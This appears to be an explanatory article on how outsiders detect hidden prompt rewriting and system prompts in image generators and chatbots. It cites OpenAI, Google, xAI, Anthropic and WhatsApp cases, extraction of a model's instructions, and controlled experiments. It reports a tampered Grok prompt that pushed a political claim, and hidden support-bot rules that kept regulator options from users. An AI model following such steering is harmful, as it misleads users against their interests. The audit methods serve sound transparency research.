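# Auditing hidden prompt rewriting in deployed generative models

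## What happens to a prompt before the model reads it

A user of a product such as ChatGPT types a request, called a prompt, and a generative model answers with text or a picture. In many of these products, software first lengthens the prompt, replaces words in it or surrounds it with instructions, and the user usually sees only the model's answer. The prompt rewriting layer consists of all the steps that change or add to the user's text before the generating model reads it. The revised prompt is the text that a rewriter passes on in place of the user's own.

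Much of this rewriting is routine, and it often helps. But it also makes it harder to tell what caused an output. If an image generator draws every nurse as a woman, or suddenly stops doing so, the cause may be the model or a phrase the company added to the prompt before the model read it. People outside the company mostly have to find out which by sending prompts and studying the outputs.

### One image request

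OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". A chat model receives the request first, then writes a revised prompt and calls an image generator as a tool to produce the picture. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the user had not specified. It also makes both animals "cute and friendly" in a "warm, heartwarming style", although the user had not asked for any style.

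xAI has built its image tool the same way: the chat model decides when to call the generator, writes the image prompt and picks the picture's proportions. Developers who already have an exact prompt can send it to a separate entry point instead.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for its current image product, describes language-model checks that refuse some requests before they reach the generator. A second safety model then monitors the text and images going into the image tool, and later the finished picture, and can block at either point. The card does not state whether prompts are rewritten before or after the first check.

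The order of rewriting and filtering can affect which requests are refused. Microsoft offered DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI image model, through its Azure cloud service until March 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation*, a language model revised the prompt before the content filter ran. The filter can then end up checking the rewriter's words instead of the user's, so a request that would have been refused may pass in a milder form. The user then gets an image, though a refusal would have been more informative.

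OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports the outcomes of 500 prompts from an early trial that OpenAI had found likely to produce pictures of public figures. The chat model refused 33.8% of them, the image component refused 29.0%, and 0.7% produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% produced a picture without a public figure, and the picture alone doesn't show whether a rewrite had removed a name or the generator had drawn somebody else.

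Newer products make these steps even harder to separate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that searches the web and reasons about a "basic prompt" to produce the final image. It may then be unclear where the change to the prompt begins and ends, because it happens during the reasoning and is mixed with material from the web.

### One chat message

With a chat message, by contrast, the model first reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, and then the user's words. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is several thousand words long and covers many topics, including tone, refusals, medical questions and the company's own products.

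Suppose a user asks ChatGPT, "What are some good restaurants near me?" OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the system typically turns such a question into one or more queries for outside search providers. If the user's IP address points to San Francisco, the query may become "top restaurants San Francisco". If the user has mentioned being vegan in an earlier chat and has the memory feature on, it may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The search step therefore belongs indirectly to the rewriting layer, because the user's message can stay unchanged while the web pages that inform the answer come from a query the user did not write.

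These queries can also build on each other. In OpenAI's second example, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. The first query restates the question in keywords. After the results come in, a later query is for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a term the researcher never typed.

More text may arrive during the conversation. Anthropic's system prompt lists several reminders that the company may send to Claude when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) fires or some other condition holds. It also mentions a mechanism that diverts certain queries from the Claude Fable models to Claude Opus 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Diversion doesn't change the prompt, but someone who sees only the answers could easily mistake it for rewriting.

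### Five kinds of change

*Expanding* keeps the request and adds detail. In Microsoft's example, its rewriter turned the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" into more than eighty words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

*Replacing* swaps one expression for another. In the DALL·E 3 system card, a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey, and Kim Jong-un on a Hawaiian beach became "a political leader" on the same beach.

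*Deleting* removes words without replacing them. OpenAI lists the removal of public figures' names among its transformations, but its printed examples all substitute a description. Another pair of images in the same document, which OpenAI does not present as a rewrite, shows what a deletion could do. One image comes from a prompt for a "Picasso-inspired cat" with abstract features and bold colours, and the other comes from the same prompt without the reference to Picasso.

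*Appending* adds text to the user's message without changing the user's words. For example, Anthropic appends its long-conversation reminder, one of the reminders it lists, to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions as a chat grows. Users can also type text that claims to come from Anthropic, so Anthropic tells Claude in the system prompt to treat such text with caution.

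*Wrapping in instructions* places the user's message inside a larger text that specifies how the model should treat it. Every system prompt does this. A rewriter is usually a language model that needs instructions too, so it has its own wrapper.

A system can make several of these changes to a single request. In the vegan restaurant query, it replaces "near me" with a city and adds a diet.

### Why providers rewrite

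The first reason for rewriting DALL·E 3 prompts was technical. An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, and captions from the web tend to be short, vague or wrong. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained a separate model to write long, detailed captions and used these for 95% of the training mix. The generator followed prompts better as a result. But generative models do badly on input unlike their training data, and few users write long, detailed prompts. So the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, "upsample" short prompts into the style of the training captions.

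Betker and colleagues print the instructions they gave GPT-4, which were to make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. One test prompt was a badly misspelled description of a small boat; GPT-4 interpreted it correctly, then added a serene lake, warm sunlight and birds. On DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts, a vision model judged 70.4% of DALL·E 3's images correct with the original prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones. Two other image generators gained only about three to four points from the same treatment, which fits the idea that long prompts suit a model trained on long captions. The researchers found, though, that the vision model was no better than chance at judging some tasks, including counting.

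The practice has since spread well beyond OpenAI. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an openly released image model, calls the use of a prompt rewriter "a common practice among open-source models". The model's own rewriter does more than add detail. If a user asks it to "draw the result of 7 × 8", the rewriter has to calculate the answer before the generator can draw it. If a user asks it to "add a title", the rewriter has to decide what the title is.

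The team also criticizes many other rewriters for producing text that is too long and drifts from what the user wanted. It argues that a good rewriter should translate the user's intent and leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged, so that rewriting "can only help and never hurt". That is a design goal, and I would not read it as a guarantee, since it depends on the rewriter correctly identifying which prompts are clear.

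A rewriter also has to suit its generator. Models are trained on different kinds of captions, so a rewriter made for one model can produce prompts that another handles badly.

The second reason for rewriting prompts is safety. Microsoft said its rewriter added guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, copyrighted characters and violent or sexual content. The Boogu Team's rewriter also sanitises unsafe prompts. The team acknowledges that on these prompts the rewriter lost more comparisons against the baseline than it won, because a sanitised prompt no longer matches the user's request.

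OpenAI found that when early DALL·E 3 users left the details open, the people in their images mostly looked white, young and female, so it tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to specify more diverse descriptions. Early results sometimes went too far. In one example, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a kingdom of tiny potato kings. OpenAI conceded that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and conflict with a user's preferences.

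Commercial aims are harder to separate because they often coincide with the others. OpenAI had ChatGPT describe branded objects "in a generic way", which protects the company from trademark disputes. The software developer Simon Willison tracks changes to Anthropic's system prompts. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noted a long new passage against reproducing lyrics. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. Cost and speed matter as well. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tested a second rewriting pass that raised its internal score for desired behaviour from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but launched without it, citing latency, performance and user experience.

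### What an outsider can observe

A little notation makes the auditor's problem precise. Let x be the user's prompt, r a revised prompt and y an output. The rewriter R turns x into r with probability R(r|x), and the model M turns r into y with probability M(y|r). The outsider sees neither of these. What the outsider sees is the behaviour of the whole deployed product, D:

D(y|x) = Σ_r R(r|x) M(y|r)

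The probability that the product gives output y for prompt x is a sum over every revised prompt r the rewriter might produce. Each term is the probability of r multiplied by the probability that the model gives y after reading r. Here r stands for everything the model reads, including any system prompt. If the product does no rewriting, r is always x and D equals M.

The numbers in this version of the Seattle skyline example are invented. The rewriter leaves the prompt unchanged 40% of the time and adds a sunset the other 60%. The model paints a sunset in 10% of pictures from the original prompt and in 90% of pictures from the rewritten one. The product therefore shows a sunset with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58.

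A product with no rewriter would give exactly the same figures if its model generated skylines at sunset 58% of the time. An auditor cannot distinguish the two cases using only skylines from the product, no matter how many they collect.

This is the central difficulty of a black-box audit, a test by someone who can only send inputs and observe outputs. One way around it is to add a reference arm, a comparison condition in which the auditor knows, or has good reason to believe, that the prompt reached the model unchanged. In the example, a reference arm would show sunsets 10% of the time, and the gap between 10% and 58% would be the rewriter's effect.

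The auditor also has to allow for baseline noise, which is how much outputs differ when the same prompt is entered twice under the same conditions. Two batches of fifty pictures from the unchanged product would typically differ by four or five sunsets by chance. The reference arm would produce an average gap of 24, which is much larger, but a rewriter that acted on one prompt in twenty would produce a gap that is hard to distinguish from noise. Keeping conditions the same is also difficult when location and saved memories can alter the rewriting, as they do in the restaurant example.

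Reference arms are not always available. Microsoft's customers, for example, could neither switch off nor customise the rewriting of DALL·E 3 prompts. Where a company offers several access surfaces, meaning routes to a model such as a website, an app or an API (the interface for programs), one of them may serve as the reference arm. Anthropic, for instance, states in *System prompts* that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API. But the surfaces may differ in other ways. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API sometimes had different safety measures, which could lead to different results. Showing that a difference in results comes from rewriting, rather than another part of the product, is a separate task called attribution.

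### What users are told

How much an auditor has to infer depends on what the provider discloses. Some providers show the rewriting for each request. OpenAI's image tool, for example, returns the revised prompt to developers with the image, so they can compare it with the original. OpenAI's help page on web search describes in general terms how ChatGPT rewrites queries, but does not show which query was sent for a particular question. When rewriting is undisclosed, users get neither the rewritten text nor a notice that anything changed.

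A product's system prompt may be only partly public. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt for current models, which applies in some chats with web search off, but does not publish the versions for other chats. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude said the product adds further blocks of instructions for memory, search and files, depending on the features in use. An auditor can treat this account as a lead to test, but it is weaker evidence than a published prompt because it comes from the model itself.

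## How hidden changes have come to light

Many hidden prompt changes became public through mistakes that users could see, such as a stray word in a picture or chatbot instructions that a company left in a web page's code. Some of these traces reveal the added words, but others show only that the system added something or that its output was odd. People have often drawn stronger conclusions from this second kind than it supports.

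### Added words that appear in the output

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make its image generator, DALL·E 2, depict more diverse people. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". The company did not explain what the technique was. Anyone comparing pictures from before and after would have seen a more even mix of people. But Offert and Phan (2022) point out in *A Sign That Spells* that a user could only assume that OpenAI had improved its sampling or corrected the model's bias.

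On the day of the announcement, Twitter user Andy Baio posted an experiment that suggested a simpler explanation. Baio had given DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and it returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words like these to the end of some prompts, but not all.

The test works because the prompt ends mid-sentence. If the user's text ends at "spells" and the system appends "black", the model receives "a sign that spells black" and draws the word on the sign. With an ordinary prompt such as "a firefighter", the same addition would change who appears in the picture, but the word itself would not be visible.

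Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, got similar results, reported in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). The prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A pixel-art version of the prompt produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". When Zhang asked for a stick figure, the image showed a man above the caption "BLACK MALE", which suggests that the system could add both race and gender to the same prompt.

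DALL·E 2 might conceivably have produced these words about race and gender without being prompted, since photographs of people holding signs often come from protests, where such words are common. But Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt supplied it. DALL·E 2 also often misspelled words by putting the right letters in the wrong order. A legible word was therefore good evidence in 2022 that the prompt contained it. It would be weaker evidence with a current generator, which can write whole sentences on a sign.

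Comparing the results with those from other prompts would have made the case stronger. OpenAI had said that its technique applied only to people of unspecified race or gender. If the demographic words disappeared when the prompt specified both, or when it described a dog beside a sign, that would suggest they came from the technique rather than the model's own tendencies.

A sign without demographic words is weak evidence that the system left the prompt unchanged, because the system could have placed its addition earlier in the sentence. For example, the prompt "a black person holding a sign that says" does not call for the word "black" on the sign. The share of signs with demographic words may also differ from the share of prompts that the system changed, since the model may not draw every word it is given.

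An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system specified a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests. Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user".

### A model's account of its own instructions

Users can also ask a chatbot what instructions it has received. However, a language model can produce a convincing system prompt even if it was not given one, because many real system prompts are on the web and the model may have learned their style, or even their wording, in training.

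Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that a user of the social network X claimed to have persuaded Gemini, Google's chatbot, to explain how it added demographic terms to image prompts. Ars Technica found the account consistent with how system prompts work. But an invented account would probably have been consistent too, because OpenAI's use of the same technique had been public knowledge for more than a year.

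Auditors can check whether a model has made up the instructions it reports by seeing if the same text comes back in fresh conversations and from different accounts. Suppose the model is making them up, and let p be the probability that it produces one particular version. If one account receives that version, the probability that n − 1 others all receive it too is pⁿ⁻¹. With five accounts and p = 0.1, that is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With p = 0.9, it is about 66%. Matching text therefore makes it unlikely that the model is inventing its instructions at random, but it is still quite possible that the model keeps producing the same invented version.

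Disagreement is ambiguous as well, because two accounts may have different features switched on, or the company may be testing two versions of a prompt. Exact wording is better evidence than a shared theme. Better still is an accurate detail that the model could not have learned in training, such as the name of a feature launched last week, but the auditor then has to make sure that the model did not get it from a web search.

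Published text can also help check a model's account of hidden text. Because Anthropic appends its long-conversation reminder to the user's message, Claude could refer to the reminder as if the user had typed it. The user might well think that Claude had made it up. Anthropic confirms in its published system prompt that it may send such reminders, which makes Claude's account believable but does not confirm that one arrived in that particular conversation. If a company has already published a passage, a model that reproduces it exactly may only have memorised it.

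An auditor can also measure how reliably a model describes its own prompt. Developers who use an API usually write their own system prompt, so they know what it contains. If the model often misdescribes that prompt, or adds rules that are not in it, its account of a hidden prompt deserves less trust. The estimate is rough, because a hidden prompt may be much longer or may include an instruction to keep it confidential. A model with such an instruction may deny having a prompt, so a denial is weak evidence that there is none.

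The last check is whether the model behaves as its stated instructions suggest it should. This works best with instructions that have an unusual effect. Almost any chatbot would act as if told to "be helpful and accurate", so that instruction is hard to test. But if a rule forbids citing privacy law once a user mentions a lawyer, an auditor can look for a sudden change between two otherwise similar conversations. Even a clear change doesn't prove that the rule is in hidden text, because a company can train a model to behave the same way without any.

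### Text exposed by mistake

Companies sometimes publish their instructions by accident, so people can read them directly instead of relying on the model's account. On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, noticed text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. Redact's founder, Saltman (2026), reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

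One block was on the page about deleting an account, which WhatsApp users can do only from the app on their main phone. The visible text said that people who had lost their phone or number had to wait for automatic deletion. That could take 30 days from deactivation, or up to a year for an inactive account in the United States. In the hidden text beneath it, WhatsApp instructed an AI system not to recommend "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority" to these users. It also told the system not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account for them, or that they try another phone with an active number.

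A second block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on the AI was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user raised them first.

WhatsApp told WIRED that it had written the instructions for its support chatbot and that they had appeared in the help pages because of a bug, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). A spokesperson said that WhatsApp did not want its support chatbots to offer legal advice. That explains the second block better than the first, because telling people that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells them they may complain to one.

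Redact has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete data, but others can check its evidence. The hidden text appears in the Internet Archive's copy of the account deletion page from 9 October but not in its copy from 18 October. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, adds that the text sat near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude". LLM stands for large language model, so the name suggested that the text was meant for one even before WhatsApp confirmed it.

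Because Redact read every page, it could also see that most of the blocks were routine, which a few screenshots could not have shown. These blocks cleared up terms that people confuse or directed a question to the right page. One block protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

The leak shows the exact wording of the instructions and, together with WhatsApp's reply, who wrote them and why. Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether it followed the instructions. If the chatbot received them along with users' questions, they were part of its prompt rewriting layer, but WhatsApp has not explained how they reached it.

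WhatsApp removed all the blocks between 15 and 18 October. However, it said the bug was that the text had appeared in the pages, so the removal does not show that WhatsApp has withdrawn the instructions. Outsiders have also lost their easiest way of checking.

### Token counts and response times

Other traces reveal that something happened to a prompt without revealing what. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers who use an API often pay by the token, so the provider reports how many each request contained. An auditor can compare that figure with a count of the user's own text:

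surplus = tokens reported − tokens in the text sent

Suppose a developer sends 40 tokens and the API reports 340, a surplus of 300. If the surplus is the same for every request, one likely explanation is that the system adds a fixed set of instructions around each message. If it is 10 for most messages but 260 for questions about medicines, the system may be appending text when that subject comes up.

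These invented figures are cleaner than real ones would be. Markers between messages and descriptions of any tools the model can call use tokens. Models also differ in how they divide text into tokens, so counting with the wrong method can produce a false surplus.

A provider may have rewritten a prompt even if the reported token count matches that of the user's original text. The provider may leave its own additions out of the count, and replacing one word with another may not change the total. Most people who use a chat website never see a token count.

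Response times are an even less direct clue. If a separate model rewrites some prompts, the product may take longer to answer them. In 2025 security researchers used differences in response time to identify several stages of filtering in OpenAI's image generators. But a busy server or a longer answer can also cause a delay, as can a safety check that leaves the prompt unchanged. Timing is therefore better evidence that an extra step exists than of what that step does.

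### What providers admit

A provider's statement can settle what outsiders have only inferred, as OpenAI's did for DALL·E 2, but how much it settles depends on the wording.

In early February 2024, Google launched a Gemini feature that generates pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were posting historically implausible results. One viral post showed four pictures for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America": a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. On 22 February, Google blocked Gemini from generating pictures of people.

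Many observers assumed that Google was adding words to Gemini prompts. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) quotes Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, who offered two possible explanations. Gemini might have changed "portrait of a chef" to "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous", or it might have generated more pictures than it displayed and put those of people with darker skin first.

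Mitchell's second explanation, that the system selects which finished pictures to display, involves no rewriting but can have a large effect. Suppose that 20% of a model's pictures show a person with darker skin, and that the system generates ten pictures for each request and displays four, always choosing pictures of darker-skinned people first. On average, about 49% of the displayed pictures would show a darker-skinned person, without any change to the prompt or the model. Either explanation could account for Gemini's pictures. The signs in DALL·E 2's pictures were much better evidence of rewriting, because selecting among finished pictures would not explain how the words got onto the signs.

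In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president conceded that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Raghavan blamed "our tuning to ensure that Gemini showed a range of people" for ignoring cases where a range made no sense (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). "Tuning" could refer to further training of the model, to the instructions around the prompt, or to both. Google thus confirmed that it had deliberately steered the images towards variety, but not that it had done so by adding words to prompts. Ars Technica presented the hidden prompts as fact in its headline, but wrote in the article only that Gemini "seems to" insert such terms.

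xAI was more specific about its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Grok, which replies to posts on X, had begun to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI stated that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and that the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Unlike Google, the company identified the prompt as the place where the change had been made. It later began to publish Grok's prompts.

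Without that statement, the replies would have left other explanations open, such as a fault in training or in the material that Grok retrieved from X. Their irrelevance was still a useful clue, because an instruction that applies in every conversation can affect replies on unrelated topics, much as a word added to an image prompt can appear on a sign in the picture.

All of these statements came after users had noticed something. A company responding to a public complaint has good reason to explain the visible fault but little reason to describe the rest of its rewriting. Its statement also applies only to the product at that time, and the company may change the rule the following week.

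### Ordinary users as auditors

Users first noticed most of these changes, outside any formal audit. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues named this practice, in which users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it. The researchers argued that users can find problems that a centralised audit misses, even if they know little about how the system works. In the cases they studied, people typically noticed a problem, drew attention to it, and then formed and tested guesses about the cause. Sometimes the company responded with a remedy.

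Baio suspected that OpenAI was altering the prompts users gave DALL·E 2, and he used a simple test to check. Others shared similar results over the following week, and OpenAI confirmed the practice when a journalist asked. Users could run these tests without the company's permission, but New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests and did not get it.

Widespread use also helps expose hidden changes, because millions of people try prompts that no test team would think of, from different places and accounts. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, gives an example in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*. It found that Adobe's image generator Firefly adapted the flags and backgrounds in pictures of "presidential candidates" to the user's country, in this case Spain or Germany. One person testing from one country would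 probably miss this. The comparison suggests that Firefly used information beyond the typed words, but it doesn't show whether Firefly added the country to the prompt. AlgorithmWatch also writes that Firefly "seems to" rewrite prompts to vary skin tone and gender.

Users can also notice odd behavior and mistake its cause. 404 Media reported that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator blocked "Julius Caesar petting a cat" but accepted "Caesar" on its own. A filter that blocks the full name would explain this without any rewriting, but someone who tried only a few prompts might suspect that the system was changing Caesar's name into something forbidden.

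Viral examples are poor evidence of how often something happens, because people post the strangest pictures and discard the rest. Before Google blocked the feature, a Washington Post reporter tried six prompts in Gemini, including requests for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple. Gemini produced white people for all six. The steering may have varied from prompt to prompt, so this result doesn't contradict the viral posts, but it shows how wrong an estimate based on those posts alone could have been. The newspaper concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear. Measuring it requires a planned sample and a statistical test.

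A more serious limitation is that users mostly find changes that cause visible errors. Suppose two rewriters each handle a million prompts. The first adds a word to 1% of them, and 1% of those additions appear as stray text in a picture. That produces 100 strange pictures, which is enough to cause a scandal. The second changes every prompt to make the answers slightly more favorable to the company's own products, and it never leaves a stray word. It alters a hundred times as many prompts, but no single user has anything odd to post online.

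The same bias affects what happens after a discovery. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI refined its instructions over time so that its image products still added diversity but mostly avoided failures like Gemini's. Users presumably got better pictures, but the rewriting continued with fewer of the mistakes that had revealed it.

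## What rewriting does where the rewritten text can be read

Outsiders can read some rewriting directly. OpenAI returned the revised prompt to developers with each DALL·E 3 image, teams that release image models openly often publish the instructions that go with them, and volunteers collect leaked chatbot prompts on GitHub. Researchers have used this material to find out what rewriters add and how much difference it makes. Their results also suggest how small an effect auditors of closed products may have to detect.

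### Copying a picture through a hidden rewriter

The clearest evidence that rewriting can hinder users comes from a randomised experiment. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people each to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes and were required to submit at least ten prompts. The 15 targets included business photographs, graphic designs and buildings. The fifth of participants who came closest earned $8 on top of their $4.

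The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three systems: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden request to leave the prompt alone. Participants did not know that software might change their words. Newer products have since replaced both generators, so the result for those models is now mainly of historical interest, but the design would suit any product whose rewriting a researcher can suppress.

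To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and compared each with the target. They used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. A score of 1 means the lists for the picture and the target point in the same direction.

With a request not to rewrite prompts, DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 on average. With the usual rewriting, it scored 0.0069 higher. Rewriting therefore removed about 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage (1 − 0.0069/0.0164), with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%.

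Rewriting removed a large share of the lead, but the lead was small to begin with. The full lead of 0.0164 was about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting removed about 0.11 standard deviations of it. Nobody would notice a difference of that size by comparing a few pictures, but the researchers had more than 18,000 prompts.

Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. This was harmful because the task was to copy a picture, so every unrequested detail was a mistake. One participant asked for a blond woman in a surgical mask, black gloves and a white T-shirt, holding a red basket of groceries. If the rewriter had added a smiling shopkeeper, the picture might have been livelier, but it would have been a worse copy. A user who just wanted a picture of somebody shopping might have liked the shopkeeper.

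This difference in tasks helps to reconcile the experiment with Betker and colleagues' finding that longer prompts made DALL·E 3 more accurate on DrawBench. On DrawBench, a picture can pass if it shows what the prompt asked for, even if it includes extra details. Jahani and colleagues conclude only that automatic rewriting can do harm when its aims differ from the user's, not that it is harmful in general.

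The 58% may be an underestimate, because GPT-4 also rewrote prompts in the comparison group. OpenAI offered no way to switch the rewriting off, so the researchers put a sentence in front of each prompt in that group that included the words "DO NOT add any detail; just use it AS IS". GPT-4 still changed 59% of those prompts, though less heavily. On a scale where 100 means the original and revised texts match exactly, the average was 77 in the comparison group and 44 in the group with the usual rewriting. If rewriting generally hurts on this task, people whose prompts were left unchanged would have done better than the comparison group.

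The figure also reflects how people reacted to the rewriter. Participants learned by trial and error, and those whose prompts DALL·E 3 mostly left alone wrote 24% more words than DALL·E 2 users did. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model, the researchers ran the DALL·E 2 users' prompts through DALL·E 3. The score rose by 0.0084, about half of DALL·E 3's full advantage. The other half came from people writing prompts that suited the newer model.

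A hidden rewriter can interfere with this learning, because a user who adds a word and sees the picture change cannot tell whether the word caused the change. The researchers did not rerun the prompts from the group with the usual rewriting, so the experiment can't show how much of the 58% came from altered text and how much from poorer prompts. An auditor who sends a fixed list of prompts to a product would measure only the effect of the altered text, and could miss much of what users lose.

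### The word "traditional"

The copying experiment shows the harm rewriting does but reveals little about which words cause it. Alsudais (2025) examined the words themselves in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*. Alsudais asked DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working from home, for a total of 1,030 pictures per model. Only OpenAI's API returned revised prompts, so the analysis of rewriting covers only DALL·E 3.

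One request was for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal in their home. In the revised prompt they became "a Middle-Eastern couple, wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The rewriter also added a traditional dish, geometric patterns, wooden cabinets and fond smiles.

Excluding words the user had already typed, the rewriter most often added "diverse", "scene", "individuals", "man", "woman" and "traditional" across all five activities. It often specified people's ethnicity, with terms such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic", and sometimes their age. It also added moods, such as joy and warmth.

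"Traditional" appeared in 88% of the revised prompts for cooking and 32% of those for coffee, but in only 10% for jogging, 4% for soccer and 1% for working from home. In a kitchen scene, the word may describe the food rather than the clothes, as it did for the Saudi couple's dish. Jogging and soccer are a better test because Alsudais also marked which pictures showed clothes that would be impractical for those activities. The word appeared in 23.2% of the revised prompts for pictures with impractical clothes and 4.7% of those for the other jogging and soccer pictures.

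The counts behind these percentages are small. DALL·E 3 drew impractical clothes in 56 sports pictures. The 23.2% is 13 of those pictures, and the other 43 came from revised prompts without the word "traditional". Sports prompts with the word led to impractical clothes about 43% of the time, compared with about 11% for those without it.

The link does not prove that the word "traditional" affected the pictures, because "From Saudi Arabia" could lead the rewriter to add "traditional" and could also lead the generator to draw robes even without that word. To test this, a researcher would have to give the generator the same revised prompt without the word, but DALL·E 3's automatic rewriting made that difficult. There is less doubt in one case, where the revised prompt asked for people "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the picture showed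 traditional, impractical clothing.

Gemini drew impractical clothes in 18.2% of its sports pictures, compared with 13.6% for DALL·E 3. Google's API returned no revised prompts, and the pictures alone cannot show whether a rewriter contributed.

Alsudais generated only one picture for each combination of country, activity and model. In a small check of ten pictures of people from one country playing soccer, five from each model, nine were again both traditional and impractical, which suggests that relying on single pictures was not a serious problem. A bigger worry is that the cooking and soccer prompts date from early 2025 and the others from late 2025. OpenAI may have changed its rewriter in between, which could partly explain the differences between activities.

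### Taking the system prompt away

With an openly released model, a researcher can delete the system prompt and see what changes. Park, An and colleagues (2025) did this with two image generators, Qwen-Image and SANA, in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*. In both, a language model reads the user's prompt with a standard instruction in front of it. Qwen-Image's instruction is to describe the colours, shapes, sizes and positions of objects. SANA's is to write an "Enhanced prompt", and one of its examples turns a sleeping cat into a small, fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. OmniGen2, which the researchers also examined, has a one-sentence instruction about a helpful assistant that makes high-quality pictures. None of these instructions specifies a gender or ethnicity for people in the images.

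These generators may not produce a revised prompt that anyone could read, because the language model can pass its internal numbers directly to the part that draws the picture. The system prompt still affects those numbers, so it belongs to the prompt rewriting layer, but an outsider can detect its influence only if it shows up in the pictures.

Park and colleagues wrote 1,024 prompts about people in various jobs and generated ten pictures for each. Another model then judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the main person. For each of these attributes, the researchers measured how far the pictures were from an even split:

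skew = ‖p − u‖ / √(1 − 1/N)

Here N is the number of categories, p lists the share of pictures in each category, and u lists equal shares of 1/N. The top of the fraction is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, and the bottom is the largest possible distance. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if every picture falls into the same category. With two genders, a set of nine pictures of men and one of a woman scores 0.8.

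Two features of the score make the generators look worse than they are. A generator that chose between a man and a woman by tossing a coin would average about 0.25 and not 0, because ten pictures seldom split exactly five and five. An even split is also a strange target for age, since nearly everybody with a job is an adult. Neither feature matters much when comparing the same generator with and without its system prompt, as in these averages over all four attributes:

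| Generator | Standard system prompt | No system prompt | Fairness prompt written for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

Judging by these figures, system prompts play a minor role in bias, although Park and colleagues call them a primary driver. Deleting the system prompt lowered the average by only about 0.01 in each generator, leaving almost all of the skew, and SANA's gender score rose slightly. The effect is probably real, because the averages also fell when a second model judged the pictures.

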